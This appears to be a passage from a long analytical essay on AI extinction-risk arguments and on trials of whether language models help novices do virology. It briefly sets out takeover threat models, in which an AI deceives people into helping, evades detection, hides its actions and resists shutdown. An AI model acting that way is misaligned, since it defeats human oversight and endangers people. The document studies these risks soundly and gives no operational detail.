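The RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, did much of what the skeptics ask for. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer describes the study, which he proposed and carried out with an engineer and a mathematician. RAND published the study in 2025. The three started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they counted nothing short of complete extinction.

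They examined nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They concluded that even an AI that launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. They thought a pandemic could plausibly cause extinction, though it would be very difficult to carry out, and they could not rule out extinction through deliberate heating of the climate. Overall, they found that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible. An AI would need to have extinction as its aim, control physical systems, persuade or deceive people into helping, and keep running after humans were gone.

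Much of the difficulty is in killing the last few people. If something killed 99.99% of a population of 8 billion, the number left would be

8,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 800,000

and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. This makes extinction much less likely than a catastrophe, but it would be little comfort to the other 99.99%.

The nuclear finding is a good denial because it names a specific effect and route, and gives physical reasons that other people can check. The overall hypothesis is much weaker, because a scenario could have a one in five chance of killing everyone and still not be "conclusively" a threat. The study also covered only three dangers, all of which people feared before modern AI, so it is weak evidence about technologies that an AI might invent. And since it counted only extinction, it would be a mistake to cite it against warnings of a disaster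 that kills a billion people.

### Why a detailed path is hard to publish

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who worries about these risks, accepts that it is reasonable to ask for details. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, points out that Szilard and Einstein did not go to President Roosevelt with a hunch. They had claims about which materials would split, how a runaway reaction would follow and what the government should do. But Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, had given three reasons why the same demand is hard to meet for superintelligent AI:

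1. A convincing, detailed route to extinction would itself be dangerous, so a responsible person wouldn't publish it.
2. A strong enough argument would change what people do, and so help to prevent the disaster it predicts.
3. Any route that a person can describe in detail does not need superhuman intelligence.

The third reason makes it hard to write a convincing scenario. Readers will think of familiar defences against familiar methods and consider the scenario refuted, but methods that nobody knows will read like magic. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* calls the full scenario in Yudkowsky and Soares's book a "sci-fi parable", one possible story among many. Refuting that story neither refutes the others nor makes them more likely. In his talk *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) says that critics call a discussion of risk too vague if it omits details and irresponsible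 if it includes them. He cut a section on specific dangers from the published version.

He says these obstacles exist whether the fears are well founded or "total baloney", so the lack of a convincing public path to catastrophe is only weak evidence against the danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a real danger would lack such a path 80% of the time and an imaginary one 95% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.95, or 0.84, so someone who initially gave the danger a 10% chance of being real should lower that to about 8.6%.

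Skeptics could make their request a stronger test by asking for a private account. People who say they know of a dangerous route could show it to qualified reviewers, who would report only whether it held up. Szilard kept his patent secret by giving it to the Admiralty, and Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their methods for attacking cryptography, yet British officials could still confirm that discovery. If reviewers would reject 30% of real dangers and 95% of imaginary ones, a rejection would lower a 10% probability that the danger is real to about 3.4%. But reviewers can judge only the routes that people can describe, so for superintelligence the 30% may be far too low.

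### The chess comparison

Yudkowsky's main reply to the demand for a concrete account is an analogy to chess. A beginner playing Garry Kasparov can't predict his moves, since anyone who could would play as well as Kasparov. But the beginner can still be nearly certain of losing. Yudkowsky made the comparison in 2008, and he and Soares use it again in their book. They argue that if a superintelligent AI were trying to get rid of us, our inability to say how it would do so would be no reason to expect to survive.

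The logic is sound, and chess shows that one can be confident of an outcome without knowing the route. But this confidence comes from a record of games. The Elo rating system turns that record into a prediction. If a player's rating is d points above the opponent's, the player should on average score

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, with one point for a win and half for a draw. An advantage of 400 points gives about 0.91, and one of 800 gives about 0.99. Nobody has a rating for taking over the world, because there have been no games from which to calculate one.

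Chess also has fixed rules, a goal that both sides know, and equal forces at the start. When the forces are unequal, skill can make up for some missing pieces, but not any number. Specially trained programs can beat many grandmasters in fast games after starting without a knight, but a grandmaster with plenty of time should beat the best program if it starts without its queen. If Richards and colleagues are right that people control the mines, factories and power stations, an AI would start with few resources of its own. It might obtain more by earning money, breaking into computers or persuading people to help, but each of these is a claim somebody can examine.

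In some games, greater intelligence makes no difference. A careful player of noughts and crosses can always force a draw, even against a superintelligence. Nielsen leaves this game out of his definition of superintelligence for this reason. In a conflict between people and machines, intelligence probably matters more than in noughts and crosses but less than in chess, and much of the disagreement about AI is about how much it matters.

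History gives some support to each side. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen thinks this was a reasonable belief for anyone who didn't know the physics, since the bomb was supposed to destroy a city by bringing together two lumps of metal that a person could carry. It worked by a mechanism that even an expert in explosives could not foresee. But the physicists who did foresee it also needed enormous factories and more than 100,000 workers to build the bomb. Nielsen similarly points out that very clever physicists still had to build a huge particle accelerator to find the Higgs boson.

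Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, raises a doubt about comparisons with board games, because we already live among systems we don't understand, built by groups who understand them far better, and mostly we survive. He expects superintelligence to be different because of the speed and scale of the changes, but calls the issue "surprisingly subtle". People would also have AI systems on their side, whereas Kasparov's opponent has to play alone.

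The chess comparison answers only the objection that a danger can't be real unless someone can describe how it would happen. It gives no reason to think that an AI would want to beat us, that it would have enough resources to do so, or that intelligence matters as much in the real world as it does in chess.

### Who has to prove what

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, try to move the burden of proof onto the skeptics. Instead of asking how AI could destroy humanity, these three philosophers ask how humanity would survive. They describe four ways: science hits a barrier, the world bans dangerous AI, powerful systems have goals that leave us alone, or people reliably detect and disable the systems that don't. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each fails half the time, given that the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is

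0.5⁴ = 6.25%

They conclude that an optimist would need unreasonable confidence to rule out a significant risk. Yet if each of the four safeguards fails 32% of the time, the chance of destruction is only about 1%, and trusting each safeguard to work 68% of the time doesn't sound unreasonable. The harder problem for the optimist is that the failures may have a common cause. If the first safeguard fails 32% of the time, and each later one then fails 80% of the time because AI is advancing so fast, the chance of destruction is 0.32 × 0.8³, or about 16%.

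Their scheme also omits the step Marcus asks about. They define "extremely powerful" systems as those with the abilities needed to threaten humanity's survival, but don't examine how such systems would do it. This leaves out a fifth way to survive, in which an AI is far cleverer than people, wants them dead and escapes detection, but still fails for the reasons RAND gives.

The burden of proof also depends on what someone has to decide. It is a rule about what to do when the evidence is inconclusive, and it doesn't change the probability of a catastrophe. Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Passengers would not think they had to explain how the crash would happen. But someone who wants to ban a whole technology is asking other people to give up benefits such as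 new medicines, and should explain why.

In the If Anyone Builds It supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the disagreement among AI experts to a case in which physicists grow larger and larger bombs without understanding them. If a third of the leading physicists saw no danger and the rest feared that the bombs would kill distant civilians, the lack of agreement would not be comforting. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that disagreement alone doesn't prove the book's thesis. It is better evidence that nobody can yet vouch for AI's safety, which matters a great deal if the companies bear the burden of proof.

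### Defences nobody has thought of

If an AI may find attacks that nobody has imagined, people may also find defences that nobody has imagined, so unconceived alternatives are a problem for pessimists too. Nielsen calls it a type of hubris to confuse "I don't know of a solution" with "there is no solution". When he was young, many people expected population growth to end in disaster, and few foresaw how far birth control, cities and better farming would defuse the problem.

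The two kinds of ignorance cancel out only if the defences arrive in time. Nielsen doubts that they will, because many defences depend on institutions, which change more slowly than technology. As an invented example, suppose that a serious new threat appears every 20 years, and that people need one year to invent a defence and four to put it into use. AI then makes discovery ten times faster on both sides but leaves institutions as slow as before. The average number of threats without a working defence is the time each stays open divided by the time between threats:

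before: (1 + 4) / 20 = 0.25

after: (0.1 + 4) / 2 ≈ 2

Helping attackers and defenders equally has made the world about eight times as exposed. This result depends almost entirely on the four years, which could be shorter, because institutions can move faster when they are frightened. The first COVID-19 vaccines reached the public within a year of the virus's discovery, when the previous record for a new vaccine was about four years.

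Defence can also cost more than attack. Nielsen cites an estimate that the United States spent $273 billion on protection against fire in 2014 and lost $55 billion to it, although anybody can start a fire for nothing. This shows that an attacker can have a large advantage and people can still live with the danger, provided they are willing to pay. (They had also had thousands of years to practise.)

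When the goal is extinction, the advantage shifts partly to the defenders. A terrorist needs only one city with poor defences, but an AI that wanted to kill everyone would have to succeed everywhere, and a defence that worked on a few remote islands could be enough to stop it. Unknown defences are therefore a better reason to doubt extinction than to doubt catastrophe.

### An argument that could support any fear

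The answer "It will think of something we haven't" could be given about almost anything. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, notes that history is full of failed predictions of doom, including fears about the Y2K bug, Malthus's warnings about population, and Yudkowsky's own claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". He adds that someone who repeatedly predicts doom can still be right.

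These failures support the demand for a concrete path less than one might expect. Malthus had a very concrete path, in which population keeps doubling while the food supply grows only by steady additions. The Y2K bug was even more concrete, since programmers could point to the lines of code that stored years as two digits. Programmers spent years fixing those lines, and people still disagree about how bad the damage would otherwise have been. So a detailed path doesn't prove that a danger exists, and a danger can exist without anyone having described one.

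The chess comparison works only when certain things are known about the opponent, which suggests a better test. Someone who appeals to an unknown route to catastrophe should be able to show that an AI's measured abilities on related problems make it capable of finding one, that its own goals or its users' goals give it a reason to look, and that it has enough access to the world to carry out the plan. Stockfish, one of the best chess programs, meets the first condition within chess but fails the other two, so nobody needs to fear that it will find such a route. There is more reason to worry about an AI agent with a bank account, access to a laboratory and a malicious owner.

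Unknown routes should also stay within the laws of physics, and the probability given to them should not grow whenever a known route fails. Suppose someone gives extinction a 10% chance, with 6% for named routes and 4% for unknown ones. A careful study then makes the named routes six times less plausible. Their weight falls from 6 to 1, against 4 for unknown routes and 90 for survival, and the new total is

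(1 + 4) / (1 + 4 + 90) ≈ 5%

Someone who still says 10% has moved the lost probability to "something else" without evidence. Thorstad complains about this habit, and writing down the two numbers beforehand makes it easy to catch.

### What should change each side's mind

Time will not settle the dispute soon. If Hubinger's estimate is 10% over a decade, he gives a 90% chance that the decade ends without extinction, so ten safe years would count only slightly against him. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who has put the risk at 10 to 20%, says people who give such numbers are making a wild guess. The 2026 International AI Safety Report concludes that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control, but this does little for the skeptics' case, because most of the people who are worried agree and are talking about later systems.

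Researchers could learn more by setting AI systems with limited resources against human defenders who have their own AI, in simulated networks or companies. If being cleverer stopped giving attackers any advantage, as in noughts and crosses, people who rely on the chess comparison should lower their estimates. They should do the same if defenders kept closing gaps before attackers could use them, or if confidential reviews of supposed routes to catastrophe kept finding none that would work.

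Skeptics can also make predictions that could be proved wrong, and some have. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. By summer 2026, the best AI systems had matched a team of professional forecasters, so a clear lead would be evidence against the first prediction. Axios lists abilities that an AI would need before people could lose control of it, including long-term planning, hiding its actions and resisting attempts to shut it down. A skeptic who agrees with that list should become more worried as systems acquire those abilities, even if nobody has yet described how a catastrophe would follow.

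Marcus has already changed his mind once in this way. In July 2025, he raised his estimate of the probability of doom to about 3% in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*. He had not found a convincing path to extinction, but he had listed conditions that could lead to disaster, such as a reckless person with worldwide influence and a powerful, poorly controlled AI. He decided that Elon Musk and his company's chatbot Grok came close to meeting them.

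Richards and colleagues propose checkpoints that are commitments of the same kind. They write that we should be "ringing alarm bells" if governments build autonomous weapons of mass destruction. Nielsen answers that the Soviet Union had already built Dead Hand, a system designed to launch a nuclear counterstrike if Soviet leaders were killed. By most accounts, officers in a bunker still had to make the final decision, so it may not have been fully autonomous. But the Soviet government kept it secret, and the Western public first heard of it in the 1990s, years after it went into service.

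## A full assessment: can language models help novices do virology?

Researchers have run studies with human participants on only a few of the ways AI could lead to catastrophe. One is a chatbot helping an untrained person make a dangerous virus. Skeptics dismiss this risk because they think nobody can learn the hands-on skills of laboratory work from text alone. AI companies and governments have to decide how much to rely on that dismissal. Their evidence consists of surveys of experts, one large trial and several smaller studies, and the results seem at first to contradict each other.

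### What the dismissal covers

Hands-on skill is also called *tacit knowledge*, meaning things that people can do but find hard to write down or teach. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, object in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the term lumps together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. They estimate that a beginner can pick up basic manual techniques within weeks, even without supervision, while learning to diagnose a failure that no manual describes takes years. They add that basic laboratory skill can't be very rare, since American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022. But those students had teachers, so they are weak evidence about someone working alone with a chatbot.

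The dismissal is easier to check if we separate three things that people tend to run together:

- answering the practical questions that virologists face
- succeeding in a laboratory
- causing an outbreak

A novice may be unable to put a model's good answers into practice, and a novice who succeeds in a laboratory is still a long way from causing an outbreak. Skeptics who appeal to hands-on skill can grant that models answer questions well but deny that good answers are enough for success in the laboratory. They usually don't give a date or a probability, so it is unclear whether they mean only the models of the time or all future ones too.

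It also covers only untrained people doing the work by hand. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that users with university-level biology may gain more from models than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models concluded that the new model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. The company therefore no longer relies on the dismissal for that group, and it released the model to the public only with biological safeguards.

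Machines might also do the physical work for novices. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026* (Teran), which draws on interviews with 21 experts, describes "cloud labs", automated laboratories that reduce the need for years of hands-on training. Laboratory robots are still uncommon, and even in advanced laboratories they usually need human help. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test of how much of a laboratory workflow OpenAI's newest model can carry out by itself. The test used harmless organisms and was run in simulation, so it left out the physical work that skeptics have in mind.

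### A test that models passed years early

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. One question was when a model would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. Most participants expected this only after 2030. When the institute and SecureBio ran the comparison, they found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached that level by April 2025.

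The test is hard even for specialists. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own areas, while the best model scored 43.8%.

Models can also give novices some of this ability, at least on tests. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices scored 5.1% on the virology test with the internet alone and 27.7% with models, above the virologists' average. Researchers call such an improvement *uplift*. Across all the tests in that study, novices with models were reportedly 4.16 times more accurate, but this figure seems to be an odds ratio. Accuracy rose roughly three and a half times, from about 5% to just over 17%.

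The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that non-experts with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely", which again confuses odds with probability. If 10% of people succeed without a model, 4.7 times the odds means that 34% succeed with one, which is 3.4 times as many. If 50% succeed without a model, 82% succeed with one, which is only 1.6 times as many.

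Anyone who dismissed the danger because they thought models didn't know enough virology was therefore wrong. Models gained that knowledge years earlier than the experts expected, much as they did with mathematics. These results don't refute the argument that virology requires hands-on skill, because each test assesses only written answers.

### A trial in which models made little difference

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to work in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters, and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked on tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus from its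 genetic sequence. The researchers gave them equipment, materials and goals, but no instructions. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%).

Before anyone knew this, 77 forecasters had predicted the outcome. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, report the median answers:

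| | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the work best, made the worst forecasts. Most of their error came from overestimating how many untrained people would succeed without a model, which they put at 30%. This is evidence against the assumption that specialists underrate novices. They expected models to increase the number of successes by a third, while the superforecasters expected models to double it. With only 17 virologists, though, chance could explain much of the gap between the groups.

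If "hands-on skill" means that untrained people can't do such work at all, the five people who succeeded without a model are counterexamples. But they had a fully equipped laboratory, and the tasks were separate and partly simplified, so Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that any of them could have carried out a whole project alone.

### What the trial could have detected

A trial's *statistical power* is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had much less power than they intended. They calculate that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

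We can turn this into a likelihood ratio. If models have no effect, a trial like this finds nothing significant about 95% of the time. If they double the odds, it finds nothing 64% of the time, and if they triple the odds, 27% of the time:

doubling: 0.64 / 0.95 ≈ 0.67

tripling: 0.27 / 0.95 ≈ 0.28

Someone who thought a doubling and no effect were equally likely should therefore lower the chance of a doubling from 50% to about 40%. If they were instead comparing a tripling with no effect, the chance of a tripling should fall from 50% to about 22%. The trial is moderate evidence against a large effect and weak evidence against a smaller one.

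The confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The forecasters' median predictions were 27% with models and 12% without, a ratio of 2.25, which is inside that range. They clearly overestimated how many novices would succeed, since 27% of the model group would have been about 21 people and only four succeeded. But the trial can't rule out the proportional increase they predicted.

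Results for single tasks are slightly more informative, because more people succeeded at them. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, reports that the model group did better on four of the five tasks. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model, and their best estimate was that language models raise success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less trust than one planned beforehand.

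### Whether hands-on skill was the obstacle

If novices are limited mainly by a lack of hands-on skill, models should help most with decisions made at a screen and least with work that takes manual practice. There was little evidence of this in the trial. The clearest benefit was in growing cells, which experts had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. In the model group, 69% succeeded at this task, compared with 55% of the others. The model group did slightly worse at assembling DNA, which starts with choices that a computer could in principle make: 16% succeeded, compared with 18% of the others.

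Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations to find out why. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the model group as choosing the right materials for the DNA task. Only 12 of them finished it, which made their hands look like the problem. But many had ordered right and wrong materials together and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 people had a plan that could have worked:

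original count: 12 / 56 ≈ 21% succeeded after a correct choice

new count: 12 / 29 ≈ 41%

The models had often given wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, say that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They conclude that later trials could find more uplift.

Their 41% may overstate novices' manual skill, because people who chose the right materials may also have been more careful workers. Bad advice from models also can't explain why the internet group, which didn't use them, did about as badly. Still, the reanalysis weakens the dismissal considerably, because part of what looked like a lasting limit on what novices could do was a fault in particular models that developers can fix.

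Novices may also improve at using models. In the trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. (By the end, people with models thought less of them than at the start, while people without them had become surer that a model would have helped.)

The dismissal should therefore include the date of the models it covers. There is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not give the average novice a large advantage in eight weeks, but much less evidence that models can't give novices a large advantage. The leading models at the end of 2026 are several generations newer, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with them. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two earlier laboratory trials, but they had only 8 and 10 participants.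 Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small test of written plans, which involved no laboratory work and produced no statistically significant results, and says the company's laboratory trials are at an early stage.

The UK AI Security Institute has also found, in internal studies quoted by Transformer, that novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. We can't tell how much the model helped without the success rate of a group that had no model, since some novices may succeed anyway, as five people in Active Site's trial did.

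### From the laboratory to an outbreak

The third part of the dismissal, that an outbreak won't follow, can't be tested directly, so the only numbers come from forecasts. In the 2025 study, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if models matched the top virology team, and to 1.25% if models enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza.

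These answers don't fit together well. Making a virus is much closer to causing an epidemic than answering questions about viruses is, yet the panel gave it the slightly lower figure. A model had also met the first condition by April 2025, so anyone who took the answers literally would have raised the risk to 1.5%. When Parry and colleagues later asked a different panel a similar question, the median was 0.3% again. Perhaps a test seems less alarming once a model has passed it and nothing has happened. People may also not be very reliable at predicting how they would react to news they haven't had.

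The trial changed the second panel's views only a little. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They expected 7% of novices with models to succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. It's hard to know whether these forecasts are too low or too high, because experts have underestimated AI test scores but overestimated the results of this trial.

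### When a precaution is worth its cost

Nobody has to settle whether the dismissal is true before deciding what to do. A precaution is worth taking when

probability × loss averted > cost

where the probability is the chance that the precaution prevents the loss. A small probability can therefore justify action if the loss is large enough, which is why Rabi told Fermi that ten percent was not remote if people might die of it.

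The experts' answers supply rough values for the formula. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, two measures together would reduce the 1.25% risk to 0.4%. AI companies would have to keep their models' weights private and make their safeguards hard to get round, and companies that sell made-to-order DNA would have to check customers and orders. Let q be the chance that models do enable half of non-experts to make influenza. For an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, the measures would prevent on average

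q × (0.0125 − 0.004) × 100,000 = 850q deaths a year

Someone who finds the hands-on-skill argument convincing might set q at 2%, mostly to allow for the chance that the argument is flawed. Someone who distrusts it might say 20%:

q = 2%: 850 × 0.02 = 17 deaths a year

q = 20%: 850 × 0.20 = 170 deaths a year

If a government values preventing a death at $10 million, a little less than American agencies do, the measures are worth about $170 million a year in the first case and $1.7 billion in the second. Suppose they cost $500 million a year, an invented figure. They break even when q is

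500 million / (850 × 10 million) ≈ 5.9%

The two people would then reach opposite decisions, and it would be worth paying for evidence that could distinguish 2% from 20%. If the measures cost $100 million, both should accept them and could stop arguing about hands-on skill.

### Why the medians make this rough

An expected loss depends on the average probability, but the institute's summary gives medians. Suppose five experts put a risk at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%. The median is 0.3%, but the average is about 2.3%, almost eight times as high. Real forecasts are similarly spread out. In the second survey, a quarter of the panel put the risk at or below 0.005% and another quarter at or above 1%. The average isn't obviously the right choice either, because in the example it depends almost entirely on one expert.

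Subtracting one median from another adds a further error, since the person in the middle on one question may not be in the middle on the other. The calculation also leaves out any benefit if q is zero. Checking DNA orders would hinder a trained attacker who never used AI, so the true benefit may be larger. But anyone can already download some capable models, and their developers can't take them back, so the AI half of the package may be only partly achievable, which would make the benefit smaller.

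The number of deaths is the largest uncertainty. The experts were asked about epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths, and I have counted exactly 100,000.

 Some epidemics would be far worse. If one in a hundred killed 50 million people, as the 1918 influenza may have done, the average would be

0.99 × 100,000 + 0.01 × 50,000,000 ≈ 600,000

and the 17 deaths a year would become about 100.

### The cost of false alarms

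Safeguards also block people who mean no harm. As an invented example, suppose that people have 10 million conversations about biology with a model and that 100 of them are malicious. A filter that blocks 95% of the malicious conversations and 1% of the rest would stop 95 malicious conversations and about 100,000 innocent ones, or more than 1,000 innocent conversations for each malicious one. Even a filter that is rarely wrong about any one user will mostly block students and researchers, because they far outnumber malicious users.

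Blocking research can also lead to deaths. If a treatment would save 2,000 people a year and safeguards delay it by three days, about 17 people die, which cancels the safeguards' whole benefit at q = 2%. At q = 20%, the delay would have to be a month. Nobody knows how much the safeguards slow research, but that figure matters as much to the decision as the disputed one about novices.

Developers can reduce this drawback without removing the safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one model. The public gets the version with strong biology safeguards, and organisations doing biomedical research can apply for the other. This helps established laboratories more than it helps a curious student or a small group that can't easily prove what it does.

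### Tiny probabilities and huge stakes

Careless use of the formula can justify almost anything. Someone who claims a one in a billion chance of saving all 8 billion people can say this is worth eight lives on average, and can double the figure by imagining twice as many people. The person making the claim can always raise the stakes faster than anyone can lower the probability, a problem philosophers call *Pascal's mugging*.

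One response is to ignore every probability below some limit. But the limit would be arbitrary, and people can divide a risk until each piece falls below it. If ten companies each add a tenth of the danger, each can call its own share negligible. Similarly, if developers check only whether a new model is more helpful than an existing one, as Reflection did in its small test, a long series of models could each pass while the total risk kept rising.

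It is safer to ask where the probability came from. At q = 2%, the chance that the safeguards prevent an epidemic in a given year is

0.02 × 0.0085 = 0.00017

or about one in 5,900. Institutions do plan for risks of that size. After the flood of 1953, Dutch engineers designed the sea defences of their most populous region for a storm expected once in 10,000 years. They had records of past storms to work from, however, while the figure for epidemics rests on opinion. The worst outcomes deserve particular suspicion. With the 50-million-death epidemic included, more than four fifths of the expected deaths come from the guess that one epidemic in a hundred would be that bad. A precaution that pays for itself only because of such a guess needs better evidence than one that pays for itself without it.

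By that standard, the evidence supports precautions that impose a fairly small burden and are easy to reverse, even for someone who mostly believes the skeptics. Safeguards on public models, an exemption for verified researchers and checks on DNA orders all seem to qualify. The evidence doesn't support keeping AI out of biology altogether, which could lead to far more than 17 or even 170 deaths a year.

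### Agreeing on the test beforehand

Both sides can explain away almost any result. A skeptic can say that a test was only on paper, and a worried person can say that the models in a trial were out of date. Both replies were fair in this case, but people who always find such a reply will never change their minds.

Companies face the same temptation with their own thresholds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that its November model falls short of the company's second biological threshold, which concerns replacing rare experts. But he complains that the scores rise with each model and that Anthropic hasn't made clear what score would meet the threshold.

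A better approach is to ask forecasters in advance how they would react to a particular result, as Parry and colleagues did. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without, the forecasters' median estimate of the yearly epidemic risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. For an epidemic with 100,000 deaths, the increase amounts to 400 expected deaths a year, so such a result would justify much more expensive precautions. A trial of the same size as the first would detect a difference between 5% and 25% more than nine times in ten. If models only doubled the success rate, from about 7% to 13%, detecting the difference would take roughly 250 to 300 people in each group.

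One of the trial's researchers, writing for METR (2026), suggests running such trials about twice a year. The first trial cost $1.9 million, around 1% of what the safeguards would be worth in a year at q = 2%. He also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good filters take months to develop. Four new leading models came out while the first trial was running. After a bad result, a company can tighten the safeguards on a model it runs on its own computers, but it can't recall a model that people have downloaded, so the trial of a downloadable model has to come before its release.

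An agreement should specify the models, the kind of participants, how much training they get, which results would trigger each precaution, and which would support the skeptics. If 300 people with current models did no better than 300 without, companies could reasonably loosen some safeguards for ordinary users. That result would not cover people with a biology degree, who would need a separate trial.
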